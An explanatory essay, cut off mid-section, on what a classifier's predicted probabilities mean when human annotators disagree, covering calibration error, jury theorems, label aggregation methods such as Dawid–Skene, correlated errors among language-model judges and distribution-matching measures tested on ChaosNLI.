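# Whether a classifier's probabilities express its own uncertainty when the true label is a distribution

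## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A probabilistic classifier is a program that assigns a probability to each label an input might have. People use classifiers to flag toxic comments, sort photographs and help read medical images, and they tend to treat the probability as a measure of how sure the program is. That interpretation works fairly well when every input has one right label. On many tasks, though, competent people choose different labels for the same input, and then it is unclear what a probability of 50% means.

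*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast, and outputs 50%. Two different situations could produce this output. The scan may be ambiguous, so that about fifty out of a hundred doctors would order a cast, and 50% is the best possible forecast of a doctor's answer. Or all hundred doctors may agree, but the classifier can't tell whether they would all say yes or all say no, so the 50% doesn't indicate which answer they would give.

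Anyone acting on the 50% would want to know whether it reflects disagreement among doctors or a weakness in the classifier. If doctors are split, more training won't change the 50%, and asking a second doctor only adds another opinion. If the classifier is the weak point, a doctor can settle the matter with a quick look, and better training data might make that check unnecessary next time. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for programs that classify text. When a model spreads its probability evenly over the answers, it could mean that all of them are plausible or that the prediction shouldn't be trusted.

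### The label distribution

The input, here the scan, is x. The label distribution, π(x), gives the share of a specified population of labellers who would assign each possible label to x. If 70% of doctors would order a cast, π(x) puts 0.7 on "cast" and 0.3 on "no cast". The notation follows Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), who assume in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that labellers answer independently, each as if drawing from the same distribution.

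Nobody observes π(x) directly, so researchers estimate it by asking several people and counting their answers. The estimate is rough when they ask only a few. Suppose doctors are evenly split on a scan and a researcher asks ten of them. About 17% of the time, seven or more will say "cast", and the scan will look like a fairly clear case. With a hundred doctors, the typical error falls to about five percentage points. Most datasets provide only one label per input, sometimes chosen by majority vote among several. This is called the gold label, and people who use the dataset treat it as correct. A scan on which 51 of 100 doctors say "cast" gets the same gold label as one on which 99 do.

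Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) give three examples of this kind of disagreement in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*: dermatologists differ over whether a skin lesion is malignant, readers differ over whether one sentence implies another, and people see different animals in the same blurry photograph. They regard such disagreement as a property of the task and object to treating it as label noise.

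The definition specifies a population because π(x) depends on the population as well as on the input. Emergency doctors and bone surgeons, for example, may give the same scan different proportions of each label. Baan and colleagues warn that a pooled distribution can misrepresent the groups it combines.

In the X-ray example, whether the bone would heal without a cast is presumably a fact about the bone, and doctors who disagree may just be unsure of it. Ahdritz and colleagues still take the doctors' opinions as the target. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) state this choice explicitly in *probly*, which describes a software package for measuring uncertainty. They count labelling as part of the process that produces the data and leave out the labellers' own uncertainty. A classifier could therefore match π(x) exactly and still leave open whether the bone needs a cast.

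### From scores to probabilities

The classifier's output for x is the predicted distribution, f(x). A neural network first computes one raw score, or logit, for each label. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum:

f_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for label k. Scores of 3 for "cast" and 1 for "no cast" exponentiate to about 20.1 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. The classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top-ranked label, 88% in this example.

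Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With two classes, scores of 0 and 0 give each class 50%, and so do scores of 10 and 10. If the overall height of the scores contained any information about why neither class scored clearly higher, softmax would remove it.

The two X-ray cases can end in the same output because of how the classifier is trained. The usual penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the scan's label. Suppose a batch of scans look alike to the classifier, and half of them are labelled "cast". Forecasting a 50% probability of "cast" for every scan gives a penalty of 0.69 per scan. Forecasting 90% gives a penalty of 0.11 on half the scans and 2.30 on the other half, or about 1.20 on average. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards 50%, whether the labels are mixed because doctors disagree about every scan or because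 the batch contains two kinds of clear scan that the classifier has not learned to separate.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, over all the cases given the same probability. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days given a 60% chance of rain. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applies this test to a classifier's confidence. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A stricter version covers the whole predicted distribution. Among all inputs with the output (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the three labels should be correct 90%, 7% and 3% of the time.

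The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here are twenty made-up forecasts, with a single confidence in each bin to keep the sums short.

| Confidence | Forecasts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
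|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 5/20 × 0.00 = 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 5/20 × 0.20 = 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 10/20 × 0.10 = 0.05 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.10. The forecasts at 0.60 are fine and the rest are overconfident.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines calibration more broadly. Over any chosen set of cases, the probabilities should add up to the number of events that happen. The twenty confidences above add up to 16, but only 14 predictions were correct, so they are miscalibrated on the full set too. Höltgen also notes that a user learns from calibration how many events will occur, but not which ones. This limit causes much of the trouble with the X-ray.

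A second difficulty is that the usual explanation of calibration is ambiguous. People often say that an event given a probability of 70% should happen 70% of the time, but Baan and colleagues point out that "event" can mean two things here. It can mean that the classifier's chosen label is right, which is measured by counting over many inputs, or that a person gives this particular input this particular label. These meanings are not equivalent when people disagree about the label.

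### Knowing a fact and knowing a distribution

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) ask whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili might reasonably put 50% on each. The answer is "head", and anyone who knows the language would put 100% on it.

Philosophers call a person's degree of belief in a proposition a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* represents perfect knowledge of the facts as the omniscient credence function, which gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. For settled facts, any credence between 0 and 1 therefore reflects some missing knowledge. A credence of 50% can be reasonable given the evidence, but more evidence would move it. This is the setting in which it makes sense to read a classifier's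 middling probability as its own uncertainty.

Suppose the target is instead a doctor's answer to an ambiguous scan. If the doctors split evenly, someone who knows π(x) exactly, and knows only that the hospital will pick a doctor at random, should put 50% on "cast". The same encyclopedia page discusses a similar principle for chances: an agent who learns for certain what the chances are, and learns nothing else, should adopt them as credences. Knowing which doctor is on duty and how that doctor reads scans would be further knowledge about the individual doctor, whereas π(x) describes the population. So a middling probability no longer implies ignorance, because a forecaster who knows π(x) exactly may give one.

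When the true label is a distribution, a classifier can also be overconfident even if its top label is correct. Suppose 60% of doctors would order a cast and a classifier gives "cast" a probability of 97%. A test against gold labels marks it correct because "cast" is the gold label, but its probability is 37 percentage points higher than the share of doctors who would order one. A less confident classifier that outputs 60% matches that share exactly, although expected calibration error (ECE) computed against gold labels can still count it as miscalibrated.

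### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

In statistics, aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about a label that would remain even if you knew the label distribution exactly. It is high when doctors split evenly over the label and zero when they all agree.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, here about the label distribution itself. A classifier that cannot distinguish cases where all the doctors say yes from cases where all say no has high epistemic uncertainty, even though the doctors agree in each case.

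Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare the Swahili question to a coin toss. Both start at 50:50, but only the uncertainty about the word can be removed in practice, by looking it up in a dictionary. They also borrow a weather example from Kull and Flach. A forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, and on another day may give 20% as a best estimate while being very unsure of it for lack of data. The 20% forecast is further from 50% but rests on less knowledge, so distance from 50% is a poor guide to how much a forecaster knows about the chances.

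How much uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what the input contains. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data that overlap when each case has one measurement but separate cleanly when a second is added. For the X-ray, the second measurement might be a scan from another angle. Doctors who disagreed about the first picture might agree after seeing both, so the uncertainty is irreducible only when the input is limited to the first picture.

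### Prediction groups

A prediction group is the set of all inputs for which a classifier gives a particular output. Ahdritz and colleagues call this a level set. The output does not distinguish the members of a group, which may really be similar or may differ in ways the classifier has not learned.

When the true label is a distribution, a classifier is calibrated if, for each prediction group, f(x) equals the average of π(x) over the group's members. Suppose 1,000 scans all get a prediction of 50%. The classifier is calibrated on them if doctors split evenly on every scan, if 500 scans would get a unanimous yes and 500 a unanimous no, or if half the scans divide doctors 70 to 30 and the other half 30 to 70, because the average is 50% in each case.

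In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) explain that a calibrated predictor may give heads 50% because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases. They stress that a model can ignore part of its input and stay calibrated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day. One may group that day with wetter days than the other does, and each may have the right average for its own group.

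The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave an argument for such averages in 1926. He held that if a man is always going to think the same way about all yellow toadstools, his best degree of belief that one of them is unwholesome is the proportion that are. The argument depends on the man treating all the toadstools alike, because a man who could tell the unwholesome ones by their gills would do better.

In the extreme case, a predictor puts every input into one group. For example, if 30% of all labels at a hospital are "cast", a program could output a 30% probability of "cast" for every scan without looking at it. Its top prediction would always be "no cast" with 70% confidence, and 70% of the labels are "no cast", so it would be perfectly calibrated despite having learned nothing about any individual scan.

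A formula in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows what the program lacks. If "cast" is coded as 1 and "no cast" as 0, the average squared error of a forecast equals the variance of the labels, minus sharpness, plus a term for miscalibration. Sharpness measures how much the real frequency of "cast" varies from one prediction group to the next.

For the constant program, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the other two terms are zero, so the error is 0.21. Another calibrated classifier might give a quarter of the scans 90% and the rest 10%. Both have an average forecast of 30% and an ECE of zero, but the second has a sharpness of 0.12, which lowers its error to 0.09.

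A slightly miscalibrated forecaster can be more useful than a perfectly calibrated one. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) compares a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain with one who is nearly always right but on rare occasions gives 49% when the true rate is 51%, or the reverse. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated, but a person who acts on those forecasts never does worse on average, whatever the decision, and often does better.

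*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on a finite sample, always predicting the base rate can give a lower measured ECE than reporting the true probabilities. The constant forecast puts every outcome into one bin, where chance variation mostly cancels. Truthful forecasts spread the outcomes over many bins, and a bin with few outcomes will usually show some gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency by chance alone.

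Low sharpness nearly proves ignorance when labels are settled facts, but not when they are distributions. Suppose a program outputs 50% for every scan at two hospitals, and is calibrated and equally sharp at both. At the first, doctors split evenly on every scan, so the program is exactly right each time. At the second, doctors would unanimously say yes to half the scans and no to the other half, so the program is off by 50 percentage points on every scan. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) identifies this as the largest loss of information possible for a calibrated predictor.

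### Four views of the number

Researchers disagree about what the X-ray classifier's 50% should mean. Guo and colleagues, like most people who measure calibration, take a probability to be the chance that the classifier's answer is right. Baan and colleagues (2022) want it to match how people's labels divide on that input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, and later Ahdritz and colleagues, think that one distribution cannot express ambiguity and ignorance separately, so they look to richer outputs, such as a probability distribution over possible label distributions. Höltgen holds that every probability comes from some method of prediction, so there is no true probability, independent of all models, for the 50% to match.

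## The view that a probability gives the chance of being right

People who use a classifier usually have to act on one answer. A skin clinic, for example, has to decide whether to remove a mole, which is either malignant or benign. If the classifier answers "benign" with 90% confidence, the clinic wants to know how often such answers are wrong. If the classifier is calibrated against gold labels that record biopsy results, about one in ten of those answers will be wrong. This error rate matters much more to the patient than the share of dermatologists who would call the mole benign, which is a different quantity.

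The clinic can also use the chance of error to decide when to consult a specialist. Suppose a wrong answer costs twenty times as much as having a specialist check the case, and the specialist is always right. A check is then worth its cost whenever the chance of error is above 5%, so the clinic should act on answers with at least 95% confidence and refer the rest. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard rule like this, MaxProb, which withholds a prediction when the top probability falls below a threshold. The clinic's threshold makes sense only if the classifier is calibrated against the biopsy results. If the classifier reported vote shares instead, the clinic would refer every mole that splits dermatologists 80 to 20, even if the majority were nearly always right.

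### Votes as evidence about a fact

A defender of gold labels can accept that experts disagree and treat their votes as noisy measurements of a fact. Combining enough votes should then remove most of the noise. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, concerns a choice between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each judge is right with the same probability, above one half, and that the judges' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the (odd) number of judges grows.

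If 101 judges are each independently right with probability 0.6, the number of correct votes averages 60.6, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer judges are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average. So the majority is right about 98% of the time, although on average only 60% of the votes are correct.

The 98% is an average over all the votes that might come in. Once the votes are known, their margin gives a more precise figure. Suppose the two answers were equally likely beforehand, and a judges chose the first while b chose the second. The probability of those votes is proportional to 0.6^a × 0.4^b if the first answer is right, and to 0.4^a × 0.6^b if the second is. When the two are compared, everything cancels except the margin, d = a − b:

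P(majority is right, given margin d) = 1 / (1 + (0.4/0.6)^d)

A vote of 61 to 40 has a margin of 21, which makes the majority answer 99.98% likely to be right. With a vote of 51 to 50, the majority answer is only 60% likely to be right, the same as a single judge's answer, because the other hundred votes cancel out. The table applies the formula to five vote counts, each with a 60% majority.

| Vote | Margin | Vote share | Chance that the majority is right |
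|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 6–4 | 2 | 60% | 69% |
| 12–8 | 4 | 60% | 84% |
| 30–20 | 10 | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 20 | 60% | 99.97% |

Under these assumptions a vote share can't be the chance that the majority is right, because the same share goes with very different chances.

Disagreement also persists as the majority becomes more accurate. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) consider twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet in about 61% of cases there are at least two advisers on each side. As the panel grows, the share of advisers who disagree with the majority approaches the error rate of a single adviser.

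Medicine offers a real test, because later events can settle whether a patient had cancer. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 101 radiologists' 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms from women whose cancer status was known. They took majority votes from random groups of up to fifteen radiologists on whether to recall each woman for more tests. On average the majority did better than the best radiologist in the group, although the gains levelled off at about nine readers. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) pooled doctors' independent diagnoses of written cases and found a similar pattern, with accuracy rising up to groups of nine.

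### The argument against vote shares

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, use the jury result to argue against treating vote shares as calibrated probabilities. They criticise Baan and colleagues (2022) for conflating the proportion of annotators who choose a label with the probability that the label is correct. They reason that if annotators' mistakes behave like random noise, the majority becomes more reliable as annotators are added, so its vote share understates the chance that it is right.

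Wagner and Abend's other example is a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. They think a model with access to the scientific evidence should not assign a 10% probability to a flat Earth just because 10% of people believe in one. This argument seems more secure than the jury argument. It needs only some evidence about the fact besides the votes, whereas the jury argument also needs the errors to be independent.

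The jury argument also needs a fair number of votes or fairly good judges. If three judges who are each right 60% of the time all agree, the vote share is 100%, but the formula gives only a 77% chance that they are right. If they split 2 to 1, the share is 67% and the chance is 60%, so the share is too high in both cases. If the judges are each right 80% of the time, a 2 to 1 split still gives a share of 67%, but the chance is 80%, so the share is too low. Khurana and colleagues note that most language datasets have only three to five labels per item, so these small cases matter. Wagner and Abend are right that the vote share differs from the chance of being right, but the share can be too high as well as too low.

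### Estimating the hidden label

If votes are evidence about a fact, counting them equally wastes information, because some judges are more accurate than others. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that no other rule makes fewer errors than the majority when judges are independent and equally accurate and there are two equally likely answers. When judges differ in accuracy, it helps to know which ones are reliable, but finding out seems to require already knowing the right answers.

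Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for patient records. Their model treats the true label as a hidden variable, and estimates the labels and the judges' error rates together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the model's main ingredient, a table for each judge called a confusion matrix. It gives the probability of each answer the judge might give, for each possible true label. A doctor who often mistakes benign moles for malignant ones would have a high number in that cell. The calculation goes like this:

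1. Give every case provisional label probabilities, based on the majority vote.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were correct, and use them to estimate each judge's error rates and how common each label is.
3. Use the error rates to recompute the label probabilities for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) describes a simpler version that gives each judge one accuracy instead of a whole table. In step 2, that accuracy is estimated as the average current probability of the judge's answers. If a doctor labelled three moles, and those labels currently have probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, the doctor's estimated accuracy is 80%.

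Step 3 is an application of Bayes' theorem:

P(true label is k, given the votes) ∝ (how common k is) × (probability of each judge's vote if k is true, multiplied together)

Suppose one doctor with an estimated accuracy of 90% says "malignant", two doctors with an estimated accuracy of 60% each say "benign", and the labels are equally common. The product for "malignant" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and for "benign" it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. "Malignant" therefore gets a probability of 80%, even though two of the three doctors said "benign".

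A later model, GLAD, also allows some cases to be harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's formula for the chance that a judge is right as 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the judge's ability and β is how easy the case is. A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 50% of the time when β is 0. An even split among good judges therefore suggests a hard case. Both models assume that every case has exactly one true label, so neither can represent a case in which the split itself is the correct description.

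### How well calibrated the combined votes are

These methods produce probabilities, so researchers can test their calibration too. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) compared each method's probabilities with the reference labels on 39 datasets with human labels, covering image labelling, sentiment, toxicity and other language tasks. They also tried temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens all of a method's probabilities by one constant, fitted on separate cases. The table gives the ECE for all 39 datasets, and for the six with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten labels per item. CrowdFM is a neural network trained on synthetic votes.

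| Method | ECE, all 39 | After scaling | ECE, six largest with many labels | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 11.98% | 10.64% | 12.31% | 4.49% |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.58% | 5.88% | 5.44% | 1.64% |
| GLAD | 13.69% | 6.06% | 4.90% | 1.74% |
| CrowdFM | 12.50% | 4.26% | 5.11% | 1.50% |

Vote shares were too low on average, as Wagner and Abend would expect, and the other three methods were overconfident. On the six datasets with plenty of data, those three methods had less than half their usual error, but the error of vote shares was no lower than usual.

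Singer and colleagues help explain this by proving that, as the number of judges grows, vote shares become calibrated only if the judges' average accuracy approaches 100%. In the jury example, judges who are each right 60% of the time keep splitting about 60 to 40 as more are added, while their majority becomes almost certain to be right. The gap between the majority's vote share and its chance of being right therefore approaches 40 percentage points. Singer and colleagues also prove that probabilities computed by Bayes' theorem from the correct model are perfectly calibrated for any number of judges. The overconfidence of Dawid–Skene on real data must therefore come from errors in the estimated quantities or from assumptions that the data don't satisfy.

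Temperature scaling barely improved vote shares across all 39 datasets, partly because when all three judges agree, the share is 100% and no temperature can change it. Singer and colleagues got better results by averaging the vote share with the Dawid–Skene probability before scaling, which reduced the vote-share method's error to 8.48% on the 39 datasets and 1.92% on the six.

Singer and colleagues also compared people with language models at deciding whether one text implies another, using 800 pairs of texts. With ten human labels per pair, vote shares had an ECE of 16.9% and Dawid–Skene had an ECE of 6.8%. With votes from eleven language models, vote shares did better, with an ECE of under 2% compared with about 9% for Dawid–Skene. They don't establish why, but shared errors are an obvious possible explanation.

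### When judges share a mistake

Judges can make the same mistake without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared distractions such as heat or noise as possible causes. For example, doctors who read the same blurred scan in separate rooms can all be misled by the blur.

Suppose that each doctor is right with probability 0.7 on 75% of scans, and that some misleading feature lowers this to 0.3 on the other 25%. Each doctor is still right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). But the majority of 101 doctors will be right on almost exactly 75% of the scans, and a thousand doctors would do no better. The votes split about 70 to 30 on both kinds of scan, so nobody could identify the misleading scans from the votes. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that each doctor is 70% accurate, because each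 agrees with the majority 70% of the time, and would assign nearly 100% probability to majority answers that are right 75% of the time. The vote share of 70% would be much closer to 75%.

Shared mistakes can also make the majority wrong about a plain fact. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports on research by Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. Most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Asking more people would only make a wrong majority more likely, and giving extra weight to confident answers doesn't always help.

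The mammogram readers show a milder version, in which voting helped a good deal but less than it would have if their errors had been independent. On average, they recalled 76.2% of the women with cancer and 33.6% of the women without. With independent errors, a simple majority of five such readers would have recalled about 91% of the women with cancer and 21% of those without. In the real data, Wolf and colleagues could raise the detection rate for groups of five to 86.1% while keeping false alarms at a single reader's level, or reduce false alarms to 22.6% while keeping the detection rate at a single reader's level.

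Language models seem to share far more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that had each received labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

If the nine models' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the gold labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss among ten model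 judges, whose unanimous agreement provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes.

Calibrating to a gold label is still reasonable where the label comes from a biopsy. But nobody can work out the chance of being right from votes alone without knowing how the errors are related. A sample of cases with independently established answers would show how they are related.

### When the vote defines the answer

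Some tasks have no later test, such as a biopsy, that can establish the true label. Khurana and colleagues discuss hate speech detection, where the gold label is usually the majority answer of a few people. They object that this hides disagreement and can remove minority views. Using the majority answer as the gold label also changes what the jury calculation means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that jury theorems need a correct answer that exists independently of who votes and how the votes are combined. If a comment is offensive only because the panel's majority says so, no such independent answer exists, and the panel can't be wrong.

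Suppose 60% of a population would call a comment offensive. A random panel of 101 people will have an "offensive" majority about 98% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. But here the 98% is only the chance that a panel of that size finds the more popular answer. With a panel of three the figure is 65%, and with a single annotator it is 60%. A classifier calibrated to the gold label should therefore give "offensive" a probability of 60%, 65% or 98% for the same comment, depending on how many annotators the dataset builder used. With a tumour, adding judges may bring the gold label closer to the truth, but it doesn't change the truth.

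A reasonable reply is to define the gold label as whatever most of the whole population would say, which is a fact, even if a social one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts socially constructed facts as a basis for jury theorems as long as they exist before the vote. A classifier could then be calibrated about this fact, and its confidence wouldn't depend on the size of the panel. But if it could estimate precisely what share of people find a comment offensive, it should be nearly certain of the label, and just as certain at 51% as at 99%. That might be enough for a website that only needs the majority opinion, but not for one that needs to predict how many users a comment will offend.

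Kohli's experiment falls between the two kinds of task, because whether one sentence implies another can look like a matter of fact, but the gold label was the majority answer of the 100 people. On an item where they split 51 to 49, a model that chose the less popular label counted as wrong. Kohli partly allowed for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed. This accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups, so most of the correlation probably isn't due to close votes. But it is still a correlation in departures from the majority answer, and some of those departures may be defensible readings.

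### What the model does not know

On this view, 70% confidence expresses a model's uncertainty about which answer is correct. If the model is calibrated, 30% of the predictions it makes with that confidence are wrong, whatever the cause.

For the X-ray, the relevant fact would be whether the bone heals without a cast. A 50% prediction then expresses ignorance of that fact, whether the doctors are split or unanimous. Someone who cares only about the risk of acting now can treat the two cases alike.

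When 60% of people find a comment offensive and a model outputs 60%, it is harder to say what information the model lacks. If no further fact settles whether the comment is offensive, the other 40% doesn't represent anything the model could learn.

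## The view that probabilities should match how people's labels divide

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan and colleagues start from the requirement that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if its probabilities exactly match how people's labels divide on every input. The usual test compares confidence with majority labels, so such a classifier fails it wherever people disagree.

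Suppose readers split 75 to 25 on each of 100 comments, with the majority choosing "offensive" for some comments and "not offensive" for others. A classifier outputs the exact split every time. Its top label always matches the majority label, so its accuracy against that label is 100%, but its confidence is always 75%. All 100 forecasts fall into one bin, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and confidence in that bin, 0.25.

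The classifier could reduce this error to zero by assigning 100% probability to its answer on every comment, but that would misrepresent the quarter of readers who disagree each time. It could also reverse its answer on 25 of the comments. Its accuracy would then drop to 75%, matching its unchanged confidence of 75%, and the ECE would be zero.

Whether this counts against ECE depends on what the labels are about. If the votes concerned a fact and the majority were always right, a report of 75% would be underconfident, for the same reasons as in the jury calculation, and an ECE of 0.25 would correctly measure the error. Baan and colleagues limit their claim to tasks where people inherently disagree and no real gold label exists. On those tasks they want f(x) to equal π(x) for each input. This is much stricter than calibration over prediction groups, because a program that gives every input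 the average split would be calibrated over groups but fail this requirement.

### A hundred votes per item

Checking a forecast against π(x) takes many labels for the same input, which few datasets have. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built one called ChaosNLI, with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For 3,113 of these items, a person reads a short text and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). These items came from SNLI and MNLI, two older datasets with five labels per item. Nie and colleagues took only items on which exactly three of the five labels agreed, so ChaosNLI has far more disagreement than SNLI and MNLI.

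One text describes a person gliding at sunrise under a huge parachute, and annotators judged whether it follows that the person is falling to safety with the parachute. Of the hundred new annotators, 50 chose "entailment" and 50 chose "neutral". Another text describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the five original annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, so the gold label was "entailment", but 93 of the hundred new annotators chose "neutral".

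The new majority label differed from the old gold label on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Even with 100 votes per item, the majority can differ from one group of people to another. Nie and colleagues asked a separate group of 100 people about a random sample of 200 items from each source, and the two groups' majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items.

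### Three ways to compare a forecast with the votes

Baan and colleagues propose three measures to use in place of ECE. The entropy error compares how evenly the model and the people spread themselves over the labels. Entropy is H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is zero when all the probability is on one label and highest when every label gets the same amount. The error for an input is

EntCE(x) = H(f(x)) − H(π(x))

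and it is negative when the model is more decisive than the people. The ranking score, RankCS, is the fraction of inputs on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the votes do. The strictest measure is the distance between the two distributions:

DistCE(x) = ½ Σ_k |f_k(x) − π_k(x)|

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It runs from 0 to 1, and with two labels it is the gap between the model's probability for either label and that label's share of the votes. Suppose people divide 60/30/10 over three labels. The table scores two made-up forecasts against that split.

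| Forecast | Entropy error | Same ranking as people? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 10 / 30 | 0.00 | No | 0.20 |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | −0.52 | Yes | 0.30 |

Only the distance reflects both the swapped labels in the first forecast and the overconfidence in the second. The swap doesn't affect the entropy error, and the overconfidence doesn't affect the ranking score.

Baan and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a language model, on SNLI in the ordinary way and tested it on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They compared it with an imaginary perfect model that outputs the vote shares.

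| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on majority labels | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE on majority labels | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Ranking score | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Mean size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Mean distance from the votes | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The perfect model gets the best possible score on the last three rows because its predicted probabilities are the vote shares, but it does worse than RoBERTa on ECE. Its ECE of 0.25 means that the majority label got 75% of the votes on average.

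Temperature scaling can't change the order of the labels, so it leaves accuracy and ranking unchanged. It cut the ECE by more than three quarters but hardly changed the mean distance. The setup favored temperature scaling, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature, 2.0, that gave the lowest ECE on the test items themselves.

An example with two comments shows how this happens. A model gives "offensive" a probability of 95% for both, while 100% of readers find the first one offensive and 60% find the second one offensive. The forecasts are therefore 5 and 35 percentage points from the readers' votes. A temperature of 2 lowers both forecasts to about 81%, which changes the distances to 19 and 21 points but leaves their mean at 20. Baan and colleagues found something similar across the dataset. Temperature scaling removed many of the largest distances, but it also moved many forecasts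 away from votes they had matched almost exactly. On average, the model went from more decisive than people to less decisive.

To estimate how close a model could realistically get to people's vote shares, Baan and colleagues built two stand-ins for a very good model by drawing 20 of the 100 votes on each item and using the shares among those 20 as forecasts. The two stand-ins had nearly the same spread of distances from the full vote shares, and RoBERTa's was far worse, with or without scaling. The comparison slightly favors the stand-ins because their 20 votes are among the 100 used to score them.

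The separate groups that Nie and colleagues recruited avoid that problem. By Jensen–Shannon distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, two groups of 100 people were 0.06 apart on the SNLI items, while the best of nine language models was 0.22 from the human votes. On the MNLI items, the groups were 0.07 apart and the best model was 0.31 from the votes, slightly farther than the 0.30 obtained by giving all three labels equal probability. The models dated from 2020 or earlier and were trained to predict a single label, not to match the split in people's labels.

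### Why the distance needs many votes

Baan and colleagues say their distance has the advantage of being a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the best score by reporting their real probabilities. The distance is not proper if the forecast is scored against single labels, which is the usual setting for the term.

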